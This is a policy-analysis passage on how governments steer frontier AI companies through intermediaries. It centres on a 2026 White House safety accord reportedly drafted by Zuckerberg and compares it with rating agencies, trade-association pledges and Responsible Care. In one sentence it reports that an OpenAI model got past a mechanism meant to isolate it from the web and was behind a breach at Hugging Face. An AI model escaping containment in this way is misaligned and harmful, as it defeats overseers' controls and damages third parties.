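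An outside auditor has the independence that the other three lack, unless payment compromises it. A company that pays for its own audit and can choose among several auditors can look for a lenient one. Private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012.

### Enlisting an intermediary and giving it power

A government can *delegate* to an intermediary, which means handing over some of its own legal authority. For instance, a statute might bar a factory from opening without a private inspector's certificate. The inspector then exercises public power, and the government can attach conditions to that power or take it back.

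Alternatively, a government can find someone who is already able and willing to influence the targets, and offer encouragement or public backing. Political scientists call this *orchestration*. The government has no authority over the intermediary, who has none over the targets, so any of them can withdraw. The accord is an example. The White House gave Zuckerberg no new power and could not have ordered him to rewrite a clause. If it had disliked the draft, it could have asked for changes, found another drafter or held the lunch without a signing.

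China's AI Industry Alliance is formally an association of companies and research institutes, but government ministries backed its creation in 2017, and its secretariat is based at a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed the alliance's pledge, which shares many commitments with the Western ones, including red-teaming and openness about models. No statute required the companies to sign, but a request from the alliance is close to a request from the ministry.

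Chinese officials can shape the text from inside the alliance, so Beijing has less reason than Washington to worry that an intermediary will replace its demand with a different one. But Abbott and colleagues warn that a government can dominate an intermediary to look busy, and that targets may stop trusting one they regard as an arm of the state. A company may be slow to tell the alliance about a dangerous fault in its model if it expects the ministry to find out the same day.

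There is little evidence on whether the Chinese arrangement produces more compliance. The Chinese companies that signed at Seoul did not keep their promise to publish a framework, but they made that promise at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, so their failure to keep it is weak evidence of how they treat promises made at home.

### Competence and control

A government wants an intermediary that understands the industry and has influence in it. But an intermediary with a lot of expertise and influence has its own income and following, and would lose little if the government withdrew its approval. A weak intermediary will do as officials ask, but adds little to the expertise and influence they already have. Political scientists call this trade-off the competence-control dilemma. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*,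 describes it as inherent in any attempt to govern through others.

Credit rating agencies show how much control regulators can lose over an intermediary. These private firms, chiefly Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, traces how American regulators came to depend on them. The regulators wanted to impose stricter requirements on financial firms that held riskier assets, but they could not assess the risk of so many assets themselves. They therefore wrote the agencies' grades into their rules, a form of delegation that gave a private firm's opinion legal force. The practice began in the 1930s and spread widely from the 1970s. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations relied on ratings.

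The rating agencies' interests differed from the regulators'. Borrowers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and these fees make up roughly 80 to 95% of the agencies' income. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies badly underestimated the risk of complex securities built from mortgages, which helped the crisis develop and spread.

Congress then tried to take the power back with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required every federal agency to stop relying on ratings and find a substitute within a year. By the end of 2016, regulators had implemented only a minority of the act's requirements on ratings. The Federal Reserve explained that supervisors did not have the resources to grade individual assets across hundreds of institutions. When regulators did replace the ratings, they often used the banks' internal ratings, so the targets of regulation now assessed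 themselves. Moody's revenue nearly doubled, from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015.

Kruck uses hypothetical numbers to explain why the reform achieved so little. Suppose regulators give an agency ten units of power. Over 25 years, the agency uses them to gain a hundred more, as investors get into the habit of checking its grades and rivals fail to enter the market. Taking back the original ten then makes hardly any difference.

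Kruck argues that an intermediary becomes harder to control the more power it had at the start, the more authority the government transfers to it, and the longer the government relies on it. Meta and Nvidia were already very powerful, but the accord transferred no legal authority to either and is barely two months old, so the White House could still drop them with little difficulty.

A government also becomes more dependent on an intermediary when it needs what the intermediary has and can't get it elsewhere. Knowledge of how to control a frontier model is essential to the government, but several companies have it, so Zuckerberg was replaceable as a drafter. The government has some expertise too, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies voluntarily share with it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI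 executive order*, notes that the center's experts may lack the classified information and advanced cybersecurity skills available elsewhere in government. Huang would be much harder to replace as a supplier.

The arrangement would come to closely resemble the one with rating agencies if Congress wrote the accord into law and required companies to get approval from an auditor they pay before releasing a model. Companies, insurers and officials would build their routines around a few large auditors, and a later Congress might find those auditors as hard to remove as Moody's.

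A single case can't show how often this happens, and Kruck calls for comparisons with successful attempts to rein in an intermediary. The American government also has more direct power over AI models than financial regulators had over the quality of ratings, and it can use that power without an intermediary. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they returned.

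### From the May order to the September accord

It is easiest to judge whether an intermediary has kept a government's demand intact when the government wrote the demand down first. Some American officials wrote theirs down four months before the accord.

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at attacking computer systems that the company had limited its release. They briefed the leading companies on the order. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

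Trump was due to sign on 21 May, but Kahn reports that he postponed the signing indefinitely while executives were on their way to the ceremony. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had formally stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called to object. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

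Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed another order on the same subject (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The testing window was now up to 30 days. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing requirement and gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework at the White House with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

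| | May draft order | June order and August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Officials, who briefed companies | Officials | Reportedly Zuckerberg, perhaps with officials' help |
| Who checks the model | National security agencies | Several parts of government | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | None in the four layers |
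| Public text | No, unsigned | Order yes, framework no | Yes |

From left to right, the table appears to show a demand for government testing that shrank and then disappeared. Zuckerberg had helped stop the May order, and the accord he reportedly drafted in September contains no government testing.

That reading is too simple. The accord did not replace the August framework, and a company can submit a model to the government under the framework and hire an auditor under the accord. A drafter in September could reasonably have left out government testing because the framework already covered it. The cut from 90 days to 30 is also hard to attribute to the three callers. Departments had been fighting over who should run the tests, and advisers disagreed in public about whether to have a licensing system, so the window might have shrunk without any calls. And in May, Zuckerberg was lobbying the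 president directly as a target, not an intermediary, which he could have done under any arrangement.

The answer also depends on whose demand counts as the government's. Trump wanted something that would reassure the public without slowing the companies down, and the accord gave him nearly all of that. The officials who negotiated the May draft wanted to examine dangerous models before the public could use them, and none of the accord's four layers helps them do that. Many voters agreed with these officials. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release.

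The claim that an intermediary passes on the government's demand is fairly well supported for the president but poorly supported for his security officials. An intermediary has the most freedom when a government is divided, because it can pass on whichever version of the demand suits it and still truthfully say the government asked for it.

### The argument from capture

*Capture* is the bending of a public scheme to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The word often serves as a general insult for any rule that a company likes, but the argument behind it has definite steps, and some are better supported than others. Applied to a firm that drafts a pledge, it runs:

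1. The drafter will have to follow the text, so it gains from terms that are easy for it.
2. The drafter knows better than the government what each term would cost.
3. The government would accept any of several texts.
4. The drafter therefore chooses, from among those texts, terms that it already meets or that burden others more.
5. Nobody corrects the choice.

Meta has an interest in the accord's terms, but a firm can also gain from strict terms. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to regulation of all of them, so even a self-interested drafter may want its rivals to take care. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the May order shows that developers don't always want the weakest available rule.

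Meta also knows much more than the White House about what safety controls cost Meta. It knows less about its rivals' costs than about its own, because they don't show Meta their internal procedures. A drafter can therefore pick terms that suit itself more easily than terms that hurt a particular competitor.

The result depends most on how well the government could do without the drafter. Suppose officials want 90 days of testing, the drafter prefers 10, and there will be no testing without an agreement. If officials can only take or leave the drafter's text, they will accept 10 days, because 10 is better than nothing. Now suppose officials could order 30 days of testing themselves. They would reject an offer of 10, and the drafter would have to offer at least 30, even though its skill and knowledge are the same in both cases.

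The White House doesn't seem to have had a competing text on the issues the accord covers before the September lunch. But if officials helped shape the draft, as some of Politico's sources said, the government did more than accept or reject it.

Meta's history suggests, but doesn't establish, that it chose terms it already met. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. The settlement required it to appoint compliance officers for its privacy programme, submit to an outside assessor and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. The upper layers of the accord have much the same structure, so Meta already knew how to run one. But large banks have long used similar layers of internal checks, outside audit and board oversight, and a corporate lawyer asked for a one-page safety accord might well have produced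 the same design for any company. Meta's experience with privacy also doesn't show that it had such a system for AI safety.

There is less evidence that the accord burdens Meta's rivals more than Meta. Five other companies had to sign it, and a clause aimed at Anthropic or Google would have given them a reason to refuse. When competitors must all agree, they are more likely to settle on terms that cost each of them little. Any extra burden would then fall on companies that took no part in the negotiations. A board committee and an internal audit team cost a firm with thousands of engineers very little, but they could take up a noticeable share of a forty-person start-up's budget. The start-up can ignore the accord unless Congress turns the same terms into law.

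The December deadlines show that the accord's text was still open to correction. They made the accord more specific but did not add anything the September text had left out, such as government testing.

### The firms outside the room

The August framework has prompted the most explicit complaints about capture. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller and open-source labs feared such frameworks would tilt the market towards the largest developers. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the White House meeting that day. Some may have been at the meeting but not at the briefing, or the sources may disagree.

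The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit, and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. ARI (2026) and the others argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage and "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture". They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but not its standards or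 basic procedure.

A company that doesn't know the criteria is at a practical disadvantage because it must guess whether its next model qualifies, which makes it harder to plan a release around a 30-day review. Customers may also prefer a model that the government has reviewed.

But officials wrote this framework, and nobody has shown that a company chose its terms. National security could also explain the secrecy, since the June order had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered and allowed officials to classify the process for doing so.

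The treatment of open-weight models shows how easily a charge of capture can fit any outcome. Some people told Nolan that leaving these models out helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they avoid a review. Others said it hurts those companies, because customers will turn to closed models that have the government's approval. If officials had included open-weight models, critics could have complained that small labs faced a burden designed for large ones. A clause is therefore evidence of capture only if someone can say beforehand which clause a captured government would write.

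### Whether only insiders can write workable terms

Defenders of industry drafting reply that companies naturally write terms they can meet, because those are the terms that work. An official who has never trained a frontier model may demand a test nobody knows how to run, or set a limit that next year's models make meaningless. The undefined terms in the August framework give this reply some support, since officials had two months to define "state of the art" and apparently failed to.

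Insiders were not much more precise, since the accord's requirement that controls operate "as intended" is just as vague. The drafter either could not write a more precise test or preferred not to.

The reply also conflates advising on a text with writing it. A government needs insiders' knowledge, but it can consult them and still write the text itself, which is roughly how officials produced the May draft. That draft failed because powerful people persuaded the president not to sign it, and none of the reported objections was that its tests could not work. This suggests that in September Zuckerberg may have contributed his consent more than his expertise, since he would not telephone the president to stop a text he had written himself. Such consent is useful, but it gives a government no reason to think that the terms are the best available.

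Some evidence could separate a self-serving drafter from a practical one.

| What to look at | If the drafter served itself | If the drafter wanted workable terms |
|---|---|---|
| What each signatory had in place on 29 September | Meta already had more of the four layers than its rivals | Meta had no particular advantage |
| Terms that the drafter left out | Other companies meet them without much trouble | No company has managed to meet them |
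| Later proposals to make terms stricter or clearer | Meta resists them even when they have proved practical | Meta accepts them once they have proved practical |

The accord leaves out government review of models before release, but such review is workable, at least for large companies and a few models at a time. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Impracticality therefore can't explain the omission, though the existence of the August framework still could.

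A record of what each company had in place when it signed would need careful reading, because a company that already met every term might have written the terms to suit itself or might have adopted good practices early. The drafts would be more informative. If the White House or one of the lunch guests released the version Zuckerberg first circulated, readers could compare it with the signed page and see which terms officials added and which the companies removed.

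## Why rivals sign what a leading firm endorses, and who stays out

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI compete with Meta, yet they signed an accord that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the same lunch, but neither company signed. If an endorser's standing affects who signs, at least one company signed because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang backed the accord, and would have refused the same text from a government official.

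### How standing could bring signatures

A respected or powerful firm could persuade its rivals in four ways, which predict different signatories and different timing.

| Why a rival might sign | Who should sign | When |
|---|---|---|
| The endorser's signature shows that the terms are bearable | Firms with costs like the endorser's | Soon after the endorser |
| An accident at one firm damages them all | Firms that the public lumps together | Soon after an accident |
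| The endorser controls supplies | The firms that depend on it most | When supplies are short |
| Absence becomes conspicuous | Firms in the public eye | Once most rivals have signed |

A company reading a draft pledge has to guess how hard it will be to keep. If a similar company has agreed to the terms, they are probably manageable, especially if that company usually resists rules. Zuckerberg had helped get the May order on AI testing shelved. Semafor reported that he, Musk and Sacks did this by appealing to officials who favoured faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Other executives could assume that a pledge from Zuckerberg would not slow them down much. Amodei's backing would have reassured them less, because he had called for a slowdown that many of them opposed. But if an endorsement persuades companies to sign by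 convincing them they will hardly have to change, the public also has a reason to expect little from the pledge.

The accord is a poor test of this mechanism because its terms needed little endorsement. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies already followed several of the practices it recommends, and a company that already runs internal controls doesn't need Meta's endorsement to know what they cost.

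Shared reputation fits the timing better. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. That model was behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. People who hear such a story may not remember whose model it was, and may come to distrust every AI company. The companies also shared a problem with data centres, which faced local opposition from both parties, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. A firm that shares these problems with its rivals wants them to be careful and has a reason to recruit them. But accidents also prompt governments to act, so companies would probably have signed after the summer's incidents no matter who had asked them.

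Nvidia's leverage as a chip supplier is a poor predictor of who signed. Google signed even though it trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself and so had less to fear from Huang than most developers. Microsoft and Amazon, which design some chips but are still among Nvidia's largest customers, did not sign. Customers that spend billions of dollars with a supplier have leverage of their own, which may explain why Huang could not get these two to sign. None of the accounts of his canvassing suggests that he mentioned chip deliveries.

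The lunch also made not signing very conspicuous. Trump posted the seating chart online, with Huang on his right and Musk on his left, and within two days a headline named Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that had stayed out. Both could apparently tolerate the attention, but Anthropic might have found it harder. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Refusing to sign the president's accord could have deepened a quarrel with the White House just as investors were reading the prospectus. That pressure came more from Trump's standing than from Zuckerberg's or Huang's.

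### When four signatures out of six are enough

Some firms stay out because they expect to benefit from others' pledges without taking on the obligations themselves. This *free-riding* can be rational even for a firm that wants the pledge to succeed.

Suppose an industry has six firms, and the government will drop a planned law if at least four of them sign a pledge. Signing costs a firm 10. The law has an expected cost to each firm of 30, which is the probability that it passes times its cost if it does. Each firm's best choice depends on how many of the other five sign.

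| Other firms that sign | Cost of signing | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 | Stay out |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | Sign |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay out |

A firm signs only if exactly three others do, because its signature would achieve nothing with fewer and be unnecessary with more.

Two kinds of outcome are stable, meaning that no single firm would gain by changing its decision. In one, exactly four firms sign and two free-ride, at a total cost of 40. In the other, nobody signs, the law goes ahead and the six firms lose 180 between them. Every firm prefers the first outcome, but no firm can move the group from the second to the first by signing alone.

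Someone who collects promises to sign can therefore be valuable without changing anyone's mind about safety. Suppose the firms decide separately and each has a 60% chance of signing. Signing is then barely worthwhile for each firm, because there is a 35% chance that exactly three of the other five will sign, and 35% of 30 is slightly more than 10. But there is about a 46% chance that fewer than four firms sign and the law goes ahead. An intermediary can nearly eliminate that risk by calling each firm and saying that three others are ready. A government official could make the same calls, but firms may speak more frankly to someone from the industry.

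The intermediary's calls do nothing to recruit the fifth and sixth firms, and a firm benefits from refusing early and in public. If the six firms announce their decisions one after another, the first two can safely refuse because four signatories are enough. The last four must then all sign. A leading firm that signs first gives up the chance to free ride, so it probably either expects the pledge to be a small burden or gets something else from signing, such as control over the wording.

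Firms are less likely to free-ride when their absence is conspicuous. Once four firms have signed, a fifth saves 10 by staying out, but if it would lose 12 from the bad publicity, it should sign. Each new signature makes the next one less necessary for averting the law, but it also makes staying out more embarrassing. Whether an endorsement can persuade the last firms to sign depends on which effect is larger.

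A government could also announce that it will legislate unless all six sign. Each signature would then be decisive, so no firm could rely on the others to prevent legislation. But a single firm that would rather face the law than sign can make the scheme fail, or demand weaker terms in return for signing.

Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled a fuller version of the problem for pollution, in which a government sets an emissions target for a whole industry and threatens to tax emissions if the industry misses it. They found that a voluntary agreement can survive free-riding. Some firms join and cut enough to meet the target for everyone, because each knows that leaving would trigger the tax. The rest do nothing and end up better off than the firms that joined. The tax would meet the same target more cheaply, since all the firms would share the cuts.

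Their result depends on emissions being interchangeable. If one power station burns more coal, another can burn less to keep the total the same. AI accidents can't be offset this way. If a non-signatory's model breaks into a hospital's computers, extra care at other companies does not undo the harm. Free-riding that only makes a pollution agreement unfair and expensive could therefore defeat the purpose of a safety pledge.

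The example also overstates the threat of legislation that the six companies faced in September. The accord set no number of signatures that would avert a law, and on the day of the signing Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. If the expected cost of a law to each firm were 5 instead of 30, no firm in the example would pay 10 to avert it. Six companies signed anyway, so either signing cost them very little or they had a reason other than avoiding legislation.

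### Firms that join for the good name

A pledge can attract the wrong firms as well as too few. A scheme without entry tests tends to attract firms that care more about the reputation it gives them than about meeting its commitments, a problem called *adverse selection*. These firms differ from free-riders, who stay outside and hope that others will do the work, because they sign the pledge and then don't carry it out.

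A careful firm that customers already trust might gain 5 from advertising the pledge and spend 2 on the few duties it does not yet perform. A careless firm with a bad record might gain 15, because it needs the good name more, but would have to spend 20 to comply. If nobody checks, the careless firm signs and gains 15 without complying. If its next accident then reduces the pledge's value to 1 for every signatory, the careful firm is spending 2 to gain 1 and has a reason to leave. An entry test prevents this because the careless firm would have to spend 20 to gain 15, so it would not sign.

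In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared environmental programmes run by four American trade associations to see whether the firms that joined each one polluted more or less than others in the same industry. Responsible Care, the chemical makers' programme, attracted the heavier polluters. The forest-products industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative, whose association expelled members that failed to comply, did not. Lenox and Nash concluded that a programme needs a credible threat of punishment, such as expulsion, to keep out firms that want only its reputation.

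Four programmes in different industries can't show that expulsion made the difference. Heavy polluters may also have joined Responsible Care because regulators and neighbours were pressing them hardest. And a government may want the worst firms inside a scheme, since they have the most room to improve, if joining changes what they do.

The accord has no entry test, and nobody has announced a way to expel a signatory. The companies that signed varied in how careful they were. They already followed some of the practices, which suggests that they joined because complying took little extra effort. But several also badly needed to improve their reputations after the summer's incidents, and Basu notes that on the day of the lunch The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. In earlier assessments, xAI, which signed, had a failing grade from the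 Future of Life Institute, while Microsoft, which did not sign, came fourth of sixteen when Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments. If the accord attracted only the most careful developers, Microsoft would probably have joined before xAI.

### Early and late joiners

The best evidence on which companies follow a trade association into a pledge, and what they do afterwards, comes from American electric utilities. In the second half of the 1990s, utilities could join Climate Challenge, a programme in which they promised the US Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned utilities, helped set up the programme and encouraged its members to join. Each utility negotiated its own promises.

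Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared utilities that joined at the start, those that joined later and those that never joined. They accounted for firms choosing whether to sign, the same problem that makes the AI scores so hard to interpret. On average, participants did not reduce their emissions more than non-participants, but early joiners cut theirs more than late joiners did.

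Invented figures show how that can happen. If early joiners cut emissions by 5%, an equal number of late joiners by 1%, and non-participants by 3%, then participants also average 3%. The programme appears to have achieved nothing, even though half its members cut more than the firms outside it.

The early joiners had closer ties to the trade association and faced more political pressure in their home states. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the early joiners' cooperation as substantive and the late joiners' as largely symbolic. By the time the late joiners signed, the programme had an established reputation, and a utility could benefit from it without doing much.

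The firms closest to the association were among those that did more, which is encouraging for working through an industry body. But the association may not be the cause. Utilities under political pressure had a reason to cut emissions anyway, and they may have stayed close to the association because they expected trouble from regulators. Embarrassment at being conspicuously absent may bring in the last few firms, but the result on late joiners is a warning that such firms may have little reason to do more than sign, since signing is enough to end the embarrassment.

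The AI pledges show a similar pattern, but less clearly. The companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023 scored lower than those that signed in July, probably in part because officials had approached the most suitable companies first. Only four companies joined the Seoul commitments late, too few to tell whether late joiners did worse. All six companies that signed the 2026 accord did so on the same day, so it has no late joiners yet.

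### The signatories of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, officials gathered the signatures themselves. In 2026, a competitor reportedly carried the draft.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sought the signatures | The Biden White House | Reportedly Zuckerberg and Huang, before a lunch that Trump hosted |
| Signatories on the first day | 7 | 6 |
| Signatories about ten weeks later | 15 | 6 |
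| Microsoft and Amazon | Both signed on the first day | Neither signed |
| Main content | Eight commitments, including testing before release and marking AI-generated media | Four layers of controls and checks |
| The president's position on new rules | Preparing an executive order and seeking legislation | Promised not to limit AI development |

On these numbers, the direct request did better. Other companies may still be able to join the accord, but none seems to have done so. When the task force met the signatories on 3 December, the White House's list, published in The Jerusalem Post, had the same six companies as in September. Three days later, Stan (2026) still counted six in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

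The list of signatories isn't evidence that a leading firm's standing brought in anyone new, either, because every company on it had already agreed to a pledge when governments asked directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all signed the 2023 commitments. xAI had not, having launched publicly only days before the first companies signed, but it joined the Seoul commitments the following year.

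Meta is the most interesting of them because it does not always agree. In July 2025, it publicly refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. That code helps companies comply with a law, so it is not quite a pledge, but Meta's refusal suggests an advantage of the intermediary route. A government that lets a reluctant company write the text can be nearly certain that the company will sign, though the terms may be weaker.

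Microsoft and Amazon don't appear to have given a public reason for staying out. Several explanations are possible:

- *Nobody asked them, or nobody asked in time.* Zuckerberg circulated the draft only a few days before the lunch, and it is unclear who received it. Lawyers at a large company could easily take longer than that over a single page. But both companies have since had more than two months.
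- *The wrong person was in the room.* Bezos founded Amazon but is no longer its chief executive, so he may not have been willing to commit it. That can't explain Microsoft's absence, since Nadella runs the company.
- *They saw the accord as a matter for other developers.* Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so each might have left the promise to its partner. Yet both companies build models of their own, and Nvidia signed although it is mainly a chipmaker.
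- *They were free-riding.* If the accord reassures the public, Microsoft and Amazon benefit without hiring an auditor or setting up a board committee.
- *They didn't want to sign a rival's text.* Google and OpenAI compete with Meta at least as directly, however, and they signed.

Free-riding may also have become easier. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reported that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, to which Microsoft and Amazon belong. If the report is right, the two companies may be able to follow the discussion of standards, and perhaps influence it, without promising to meet them. The same arrangement could also encourage them to sign, since it would replace Meta with a body they help run.

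Microsoft's signature on the Dumfries House Principles in December is a small piece of evidence that who drafts a pledge matters. Microsoft had stayed out of a text drafted by a competitor, but within about ten weeks it signed this one, which came from a nonprofit that sells no AI models. However, Amazon, Meta and xAI were not among the five companies that LaCasse listed as signing the principles, and a reluctance to sign rivals' texts would not explain their absence.

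Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show how much the route mattered, because too much else changed. The terms were different, and a company might accept a duty to test its models but object to a new board committee. The threat of legislation was weaker in 2026, which should have reduced signatures whoever asked for them, while the summer's incidents and the president's personal invitation should have increased them. The companies also had far more money at stake and openly disagreed about whether to slow down. With only two pledges to compare, any of these differences could account for the two missing names, and some could be masking an effect of Zuckerberg's and Huang's support.

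A better test would be for officials to offer the same pledge at the same time to a dozen smaller developers, approach half directly and half through a leading firm, and compare how many in each group sign. If one of the six companies said it had planned to refuse until Huang called, that would also be stronger evidence that a leading firm's standing matters than anything in the list of signatories.

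## Whether firms can police one another

On the day of the signing, President Trump explained why a pledge with no penalties would still hold. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters. "They're really going to be policing each other." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported the remark in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, before the text of the accord came out. Under that text, each company instead checks its own controls, and Basu summarized the terms as "police yourselves". Nothing in the four layers requires or entitles Anthropic to examine OpenAI's controls.

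Companies could still police each other without a clause that tells them to. A *peer sanction* is a cost that firms or their joint body impose on a member that breaks a pledge. It might be expulsion from a trade association, an awkward hour in front of other chief executives or the loss of shared insurance. It needs:

1. someone who can see the breach,
2. a cost that the other firms are able to impose,
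3. a reason to impose it on a colleague.

Firms have difficulty policing one another because punishing a violator is costly for the firm that does it. Suppose one of six firms stops checking its models, and the resulting accident risk costs each of the other five an expected 20. Exposing the firm would remove that risk but cost the accuser 30 in legal fees and lost goodwill. No firm will do it alone, since it would pay 30 to save 20, even though the five together stand to lose 100. If they share the cost through a joint body, each pays 6 and saves 20. This is the argument for having an industry association police its members. But the association depends on its members' fees, so it may be slow to act against one of them.

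### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is the best-studied case of firms policing one another. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, concluded that each company now had to act as its "brothers' keeper".

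The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada and that the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1989. The association had about 180 members and made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than a hundred management practices, which specified the procedures firms should have but not the results they should achieve. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

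The association policed its members gently. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not removed any for that reason when King and Lenox wrote. This restraint was partly due to competition law, which limits how far rivals can jointly punish a competitor. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year where leading firms could identify those falling behind and put pressure on them.

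Chemical companies therefore had a strong reason to police each other, but little ability to detect breaches and almost no means of punishing them. King and Lenox tested whether the motive was enough. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total they would expect for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

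Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about this result because members might have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. When they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The firmer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign of members improving faster.

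Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, it did some good that a comparison of members with non-members would miss, but through outside pressure rather than members policing each other.

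In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more thoroughly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They used pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether it would be a member. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because officials in New Jersey want it to clean up a plant there. Those officials have no say over Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution changes in Louisiana, membership is a more likely cause. The method assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which the researchers tested statistically.

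Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members did not reduce their pollution relative to their size any more than comparable non-members. In several of the analyses, joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year's progress. The final published version covers 3,278 plants and reports larger increases of 15.9% for toxicity-weighted pollution and 15.1% for pollution relative to size. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate roughly doubled between drafts, but neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner. King and Lenox did not find this either.

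According to King and Lenox, joining a safety programme could make a firm dirtier because membership works as a "smoke screen". Outsiders who cannot measure a firm's performance judge it by its membership, so they cannot tell a careless member from a careful one. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted practice. Membership therefore removes some of the pressure on a firm to be careful, and without inspections or penalties nothing replaces that pressure.

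The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. The difference between accidents and pollution fits the listed conditions for peer sanctions. Explosions are widely reported and hurt other chemical companies, whereas few people notice a slow rise in emissions recorded in a government database. However, firms also have more reason of their own to prevent explosions, which destroy their plants and injure their staff, so the result doesn't prove that peer pressure improved safety.

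A self-regulation programme can even weaken its members' motive to police one another. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis in the industry, then shrank once the companies had set up a body to regulate themselves. The members wanted that protection, but a company that suffers less from another's accidents has less reason to confront it about them.

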